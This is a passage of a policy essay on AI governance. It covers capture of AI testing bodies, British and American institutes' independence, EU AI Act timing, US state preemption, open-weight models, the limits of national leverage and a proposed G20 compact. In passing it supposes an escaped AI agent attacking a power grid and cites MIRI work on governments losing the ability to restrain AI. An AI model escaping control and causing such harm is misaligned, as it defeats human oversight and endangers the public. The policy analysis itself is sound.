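A second route is the movement of staff between government and industry. Matt Clifford, formerly the British prime minister's AI adviser, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. In 2026 Clifford accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain ARIA's chair. The MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so its chair could learn things that are commercially useful to a developer. ARIA isn't a regulator,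 however, and Onwurah doesn't allege in the letter that Clifford misused the position.

The White House, by contrast, removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days, when it realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would rule out many of the best candidates, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. Because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, outsiders can't tell whether it was guarding against a conflict of interest or punishing the company. A published rule on previous employment would have made its motive clearer.

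Officials also depend on companies for information. In the November calls, Andy Burnham also asked Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis what governments should be doing. They are sensible people to ask, but both run companies the answer would affect. An authority with its own test results can check some of what companies say. In 2024, MPs found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before release (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*), so it could not check claims about those models against its own pre-release tests.

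Of the ways officials can lose their independence, sharing developers' outlook is the hardest to document. Testers and developers often trained together, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers. Officials may then judge a precaution by whether other developers take it rather than whether it is good enough, and may neglect harms that neither group studies. No public evidence shows how far this has affected AISI or the AI Office, and agreement between officials and developers could mean that both are right.

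### Keeping the contact and limiting the influence

Officials also learn from close contact with companies. OpenAI's engineers can explain in an afternoon why a monitoring system misses something, whereas an official with only the documents might need weeks to work it out. AISI works closely with developers but has published unfavourable findings about their models. Keeping officials at a distance would protect them from some influence but make them more dependent on what companies choose to write down.

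Some safeguards limit companies' influence over public authorities without ending contact between them. In Gujarat, random rechecks were part of a package of reforms that made auditors more honest. A public tester could adapt them by having a second team repeat a sample of the first team's tests.

Some evidence also supports rotation. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap doesn't prove capture, since state examiners may have had fewer resources or worried more about the local economy. But rotation revealed the difference, and it could also reveal differences between two teams testing the same developer.

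Rules on officials' future jobs need more care. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This supports keeping officials away from decisions about likely employers, but it doesn't show how long officials should be barred from joining those firms after they leave. A long ban would put off the specialists that governments already struggle to recruit. A shorter, paid ban might work better. If ten testers earning $200,000 a year left each year and each received six months' salary, it would cost $1 million a year.

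### Independence from ministers

An authority that resists pressure from industry may still give in to its own government. CAISI lost two directors within about three months, and the administration decided to halt its publishing, according to Transformer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Even if that is true, the centre's findings could still come under political pressure.

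H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish. To protect particular findings, the centre would also need a right to publish its results on a fixed schedule, with narrow exceptions for security, and a director whom the president couldn't easily dismiss for an unwelcome report.

Britain has had less trouble, but AISI sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. That helps AISI's evidence reach ministers but may make it harder for the institute to contradict them. Parliament has less reliable access. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested. A statute could require the institute to report to Parliament as well as to ministers.

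### Whether the tester should be the regulator

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator separate from AISI. It says voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and the government must protect both. Separation is one way to do so, since developers are warier of a tester that can fine them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants an independent regulator (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

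ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI the regulator. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, large data centres would need a second, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The government has shown little interest in giving AISI this role. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

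The best argument for combining the two jobs is that Britain has few people who can do either. A separate regulator would have to hire some of AISI's staff or rely on findings that its own officials couldn't fully judge. Handing a case from one body to the other would also take time. Voluntary cooperation is less useful than it seems if it fails when a developer or a foreign government objects, as it did for some models in 2024 and again in September 2026.

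One body can both test products and regulate them, as the American National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does when it crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. But it can buy a car without asking the manufacturer. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model has more to lose by threatening a fine, because the developer could refuse access. In aviation, the American body that investigates crashes has been independent of the transport department since 1975, as the department's own aviation regulator may have contributed to a crash. A combined AI authority would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to investigate a disaster involving a model it had tested and found safe.

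On balance, keeping AISI separate from the regulator looks better for Britain, provided that the regulator has a legal right of access and can send AISI's testers in under it. The hard part is deciding what AISI must report to the regulator. Companies would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it reported every weakness, but if it could keep everything confidential, the regulator might not hear of a grave danger it could have stopped. A law could require AISI to report any finding above a stated level of severity and let it handle lesser faults with the developer. The AI Office, which has testers and enforcers in one organisation, will eventually provide some evidence of how much combining them reduces companies' candour, but its powers are still too new to judge.

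### Writing rules faster than models change

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. This summer, legislators delayed the main duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*).

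Anthropic, by comparison, released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks apart. At that rate, a company would release eight models between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. Even the procedural rules for enforcement took about four months to go from draft to final text. Uuk notes that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has accused the Commission of working in ways that don't suit such a fast-moving technology.

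Most new models don't need a new rule, so the problem is smaller than this comparison makes it look. A duty to assess severe risks, for example, also applies to models released later. The technical details do go out of date, such as which tests count as adequate and how much computing power marks a frontier model. Legislators can therefore put the lasting duties in the statute and delegate these details to an authority that can revise them more quickly.

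The EU can adjust its oversight of powerful AI models in several ways. Independent experts wrote its code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission can have the code updated without new legislation, but signing is voluntary and Meta has refused. The Commission can also change the threshold of 10^25 training operations through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. It can act faster by designating a particular model as a systemic risk, even if the model's training fell below the threshold. This requires no new rule, but staff at the AI Office have to notice the model and make the case for designating it.

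Officials who can review a threshold should be able to both raise and lower it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act apparently did not allow both. A yearly review with published evidence would show sooner whether a threshold had become too high or too low.

Delegation gives officials power that voters can less easily see, and each revision gives well-funded companies another chance to lobby. Delegation also requires staff. If an understaffed authority missed its yearly review and the threshold lapsed, developers would escape their duties, so the old threshold should stay in force until officials replace it. Officials should also have to explain the missed review to the legislature, which may then learn that it has given the authority too few staff.

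## National borders, competing governments and the reach of the law

A regulator with enough staff and up-to-date rules may still be unable to make a foreign developer obey. Its leverage depends on what its government can take away from the company. If the company has its headquarters in the country, the government can seize its assets and prosecute its managers. If the company has many customers there, the government can bar it from selling to them. The government can also inspect or switch off local data centres, and if it controls the supply of advanced chips, it can limit how much computing power the company gets anywhere.

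The United States has all of these kinds of leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts Europe's share of AI computing at 5%.

| Source of leverage | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
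| Headquarters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Mistral | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner |
| Customers | about 340 million people | about 450 million people | about 70 million people |
| Data centres | far more than any other Western country | a small share | a small share |
| Chips | designs most AI chips and restricts their export | the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need | little direct control |

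The EU's leverage over AI companies comes mostly from its market. ASML, which supplies machines to chip factories, gives the EU some influence over chips, but the Dutch government issues the export licences. Cutting off those factories to put pressure on a software company in California would also hurt almost everyone who uses a computer.

Market size also limits how heavily a government can punish a company without driving it out. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, including $4 billion from the EU and $800 million from Britain. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million, or 15% of its yearly revenue from the EU but 75% of that from Britain. The company would probably pay the fine to stay in the EU, but it might leave Britain if it expected several such fines.

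Control over market access also gives a government little power over internal deployment. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in London, but if a developer in Texas runs a model only on its own machines, there are no British sales to restrict. American authorities are best placed to regulate that model, so other countries depend heavily on how well they do it.

### The British dispute over access

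On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, told a conference in Doha that AI developers should open their models, including open-weight ones, to independent testing before release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026).

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was asked the next day whether the law should force developers to allow such tests. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he answered that frontier models come from the United States and, some time later, from China, and that if a British law led Britain to lose access to them, its officials would have nothing to test. He said that having "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having all the developers and no regulation. He preferred preparedness, work with partners and more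 British AI companies. Liam Byrne wants legislation, and the business committee he chairs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill.

Metreweli's position lies between theirs. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared AI with aviation and medicine, where the law requires manufacturers to submit to testing. But CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* quotes Metreweli as saying that the threats require people "not to wait to be compelled". The speech therefore supports Byrne on the need for testing but does not clearly support a law requiring it.

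Reynolds's argument covers both British customers' access to a model and AISI's access to test it before it goes on sale. A law might affect the two differently, because a company that refused to let AISI test early might still want British customers.

Britain lost some early access in September, even though it had not passed a law, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the White House changed its mind after lobbying by the British AI minister. That gives Reynolds a better argument than the one about companies leaving, because a law that annoyed Washington could make future lobbying harder.

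### What 375 model releases show

The best evidence on customers' access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared when each model was released in the EU and the UK with when it was released in the US, and used public sources to judge why any delay had happened.

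Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Those percentages imply about 41 and 26 cases, so the study's total of 68 apparently counts a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. The researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56 cases (82%). Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

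Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to releasing frontier AI in Europe, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo's headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026), is fair for the period studied, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of that period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

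The delays seldom affected the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. While Claude 3 Opus ranked highest, the EU waited 71 days for its web version, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. Meta caused a disproportionate share of the delays, holding back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld or delayed a publicly released model in either place.

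The British and European data protection laws are broadly similar, so the difference between 7% and 11% can't come mainly from their content. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing the rules more strictly and taking longer to explain how they apply to language models. A British testing law might therefore cause fewer delays if it stated from the start which models it covered and how long the tests could take.

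The study can't show what compulsory testing would do, because neither place had it during those eight years. It also doesn't cover Chinese developers, since all four companies are American. The causes are uncertain because a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator, and outsiders have only its public statements. The study counts a minor update and a major new model equally, and it can't detect a model that a company held back everywhere because of European law.

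Even with these limits, the results don't support the fear that companies would leave Britain over a modest legal duty. Much stricter laws on personal data delayed some products, but the companies stayed. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The June export controls on Anthropic's models are the obvious example.

Parliament could reduce the remaining risk by excusing a developer from British testing while a binding order from its home government forbids the testing. A request from the White House, like the one in September, would not be enough. Companies would then never have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and they would have a legal reason to refuse informal pressure. Washington could still issue a binding order, but if it did, Britain would be no worse off than it is now.

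### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The United States has a version of the same problem inside its borders, because states want to regulate companies that serve the whole country. Congress can override state laws by setting a federal ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a federal floor, which lets them require more but not less. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could shorten the deadline to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

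The industry has long wanted a federal limit on how strictly states can regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress to set the limit.

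In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would have displaced laws that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

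The FRONTIER Act of July was narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which the bill itself would regulate. States still could not go beyond the federal rules on those three subjects. Trahan's November proposal would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes at the time of Lau and colleagues' report.

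The best argument for a single rulebook is that a developer usually trains one model for the entire country. If California requires a safeguard, people in Ohio also get it and pay for it, though they can't vote in California. Complying with several sets of rules also raises legal costs, which a new company can afford less easily than Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on its own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is of very little use for judging a few frontier laws that apply to perhaps ten companies.

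Defenders of state regulation argue that Congress often fails to act. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who calls state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies to account. States have also tested the rules that Congress now wants to copy. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the June draft takes some of its wording almost verbatim from California's law on frontier developers.

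Bullock nevertheless thinks states are poorly equipped to run such laws. Illinois would require audits but give no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so companies could look for the most lenient auditor. California can't make xAI publish more than the bare outline of a safety framework the company has produced. A federal department has more experience writing and enforcing technical rules. Bullock would accept states giving up their frontier safety laws in exchange for strong federal versions of the same duties, but judged the June draft harmful overall because it would preempt far more than those laws.

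A floor seems the better choice until the federal system has shown that it works. Congress could remove much of the duplication by letting a federal incident report satisfy any state duty to report the same facts. Deciding which law is more protective is harder. A state might require a brief report within 24 hours where federal law requires a fuller one within 72, or require an auditor to publish findings that federal law lets the company redact. Unless the bill explains how to compare such rules, courts will have to decide, and companies won't know in the meantime which rule to follow.

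### What the November elections changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A federal law that sets weak duties and bars states from going further is therefore less likely to pass. A law that sets minimum duties and lets states add to them is more likely to pass the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, so with 56 Democrats it would need at least four Republicans. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Trump could veto anything stronger. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 Democrats, that would require at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

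The state election results may matter sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If Congress does nothing, existing state laws stay in force and more states can pass their own, so a deadlock now favours the states. This may make developers more willing to accept a federal minimum standard, particularly one that limits duplication.

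In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two subjects, so many of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than frontier models. The poll also doesn't show what they think about preemption.

### Trade retaliation against European enforcement

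The EU can fine an American developer, but the American government can respond by punishing European companies that have nothing to do with AI. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December 2025, less than two weeks after the Commission fined X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets. Both threats concerned digital taxes and the rules for online platforms and markets. They don't show that the US would retaliate over the AI Act, but the Commission has good reason to consider that risk.

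The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. At that volume, each percentage point of a retaliatory tariff on all of them would cost about €5 billion a year, shared between European exporters and American buyers. That is far more than the largest fine the AI Act allows for a developer with $20 billion in turnover. A car manufacturer facing the tariff would lobby its government to stop the Commission from imposing the fine, even if the fine was justified.

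The EU can retaliate too. Its anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict trade, investment or services in response to economic pressure if a qualified majority of member states agrees that coercion has occurred. Countries that export a lot to the United States may not agree. A threat of retaliation can work even if no one carries it out, and outsiders will struggle to detect when it has worked. If the Commission doesn't open a case against an American developer, the reason could be fear of tariffs, weak evidence or a lack of staff.

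The Commission can lower the risk by starting with information requests and model evaluations, which cost a developer far less than a fine and are harder to portray as a tax on American success. It should also apply the same tests to Mistral and to Chinese companies, and publish its reasons for any fine. These steps would make a charge of discrimination harder to sustain, though they would not deter a president who opposed any foreign regulation.

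### Whether regulation hands the lead to China

Competition with China is a common argument against both state and federal rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that companies and countries find it hard to slow down alone because one that pauses could lose years of work while the others continue, and the world would be no safer. They note that Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, also accepts that democracies may feel they must keep their lead over China.

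How much a rule would reduce the lead depends on what it requires. Filing an incident report takes a few people a few days. A 30-day review delays a product but does not stop the developer from training the next one. A six-month halt to training could use up most of the four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight Chinese models that AISI measured in cyber tasks. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a unilateral halt but a weak one against reporting, testing and audits.

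The tests of Kimi K3 in July give some idea of the lead. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the Chinese model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

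Chips probably affect this lead more than safety rules do. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model. In November the department issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Having approved those sales, the administration has little basis for claiming that a quarterly safety report would make America lose the race.

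AI companies have financial reasons to move quickly, in addition to competition with China. By one estimate, Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs revenue from new models whatever China does. Chinese developers also face regulation. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to register with its internet regulator, although much of that regime concerns political content.

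### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights weakens every kind of leverage that governments have over its original developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download in a little over two hours. Britain could then fine Moonshot or ban it from selling anything, but the downloaded copy would still work.

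An American developer that withholds a dangerous model delays only the people who can't get a good substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model published in January 2025 with six smaller versions. The release shortened any lead an American company could gain by withholding a similar model. The effect varies by user, since a large firm can run the full model while an amateur may be able to run only one of the smaller versions.

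A developer can't easily monitor a model after publishing it, so the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). These measures help with a company such as Mistral, which has offices and customers in Europe, but do little about a developer that has neither and is content to let others distribute its models.

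Governments can still regulate the largest models through the cloud companies and other hosts that run them, because few individuals own the hardware to run such models themselves. A government could require cloud companies on its territory to check who rents large numbers of chips, refuse customers who use a model for attacks, and host only models that have passed certain tests. It could also bar hospitals and banks from using untested models, though none of these rules would stop a criminal who rents machines abroad.

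Such rules would need a new trigger. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the main compute thresholds and finds that none covers the computation used to run a model. A rule for hosts could instead apply once a customer rents a certain number of chips. But hosts would then have to monitor their customers, and a company using an AI model for confidential medical research would reasonably object if that meant reading its data. Checking identities and total usage would intrude less than inspecting each request, but would also catch less.

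Open-weight models are attractive to countries without a frontier developer because no foreign government can withdraw a copy that, for example, a British hospital already runs on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such models as insurance against losing access to American ones, along with negotiated guarantees of access and computing capacity shared between neighbouring countries. A British government that banned all untested open models would lose some of this insurance, so it makes more sense for AISI to test the important ones.

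### Whether governments are losing the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. It says that to limit training internationally, governments would have to gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check one another's compliance.

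The paper describes 15 developments that could make this harder and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in training methods, which reduces the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the fast one. At the fast rate, a compute threshold would be out of date soon after a legislature passed it.

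Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be equally hard to reverse. Even if the weights are never published, the developer makes many copies during training and cannot reliably prove to another country that it has deleted them all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett concludes that governments would find it much easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to control its use afterwards.

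This is convincing about the order in which governments should act, but less so about how urgent each step is. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and recommends acting early for that reason. But the same reasoning would have supported acting early in 2020 or 2023, and a government can't use it to decide how much to spend now. The definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad. It includes any model that someone could modify to help build a harmful one, which might describe several open models already available.

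Barnett says the recommended measures would impose relatively small burdens today. That is probably true of incident reports, whistleblower protection and a list of large chip stockpiles, which would be useful even if governments never restrained AI. It is more doubtful of the proposal to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them use cloud services instead, because universities and smaller countries would depend even more on a few American companies, and through them on the American government. Chips that report their location would help to detect smuggling, but other countries might not trust an American device that has to stay switched on for the chip to work.

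### Prospects for a G20 agreement

Other countries could gain leverage by acting together, and Britain will try to arrange this when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims:

- humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
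- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public shares in the benefits.

AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

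A binding agreement looks unlikely. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its members' promises. Reynolds told LBC in *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* that a global pause isn't possible now and would need the United States to take part, but didn't rule one out for ever.

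Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. AI models are harder to count than missiles because they are files, which someone can copy without removing the original. Data centres would be easier to inspect than models, but some of them do military work.

Smaller agreements with China are more plausible. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that Metreweli proposed hotlines, incident reporting and shared work on testing. A hotline would let Beijing tell Washington that an attack on a power grid came from an escaped AI agent rather than the Chinese army. Both governments would benefit from that message, and neither would have to reveal how its models work. But Washington would find the message hard to believe, since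 a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing.

Countries willing to go further could agree to recognise one another's tests. If Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada all required the same evaluation before a model went on sale, a developer would need to pass it only once. A company might leave Britain over a British rule, but it would find it much harder to give up its customers in all four markets. The US government could still object, but it would have to threaten several allies at once.
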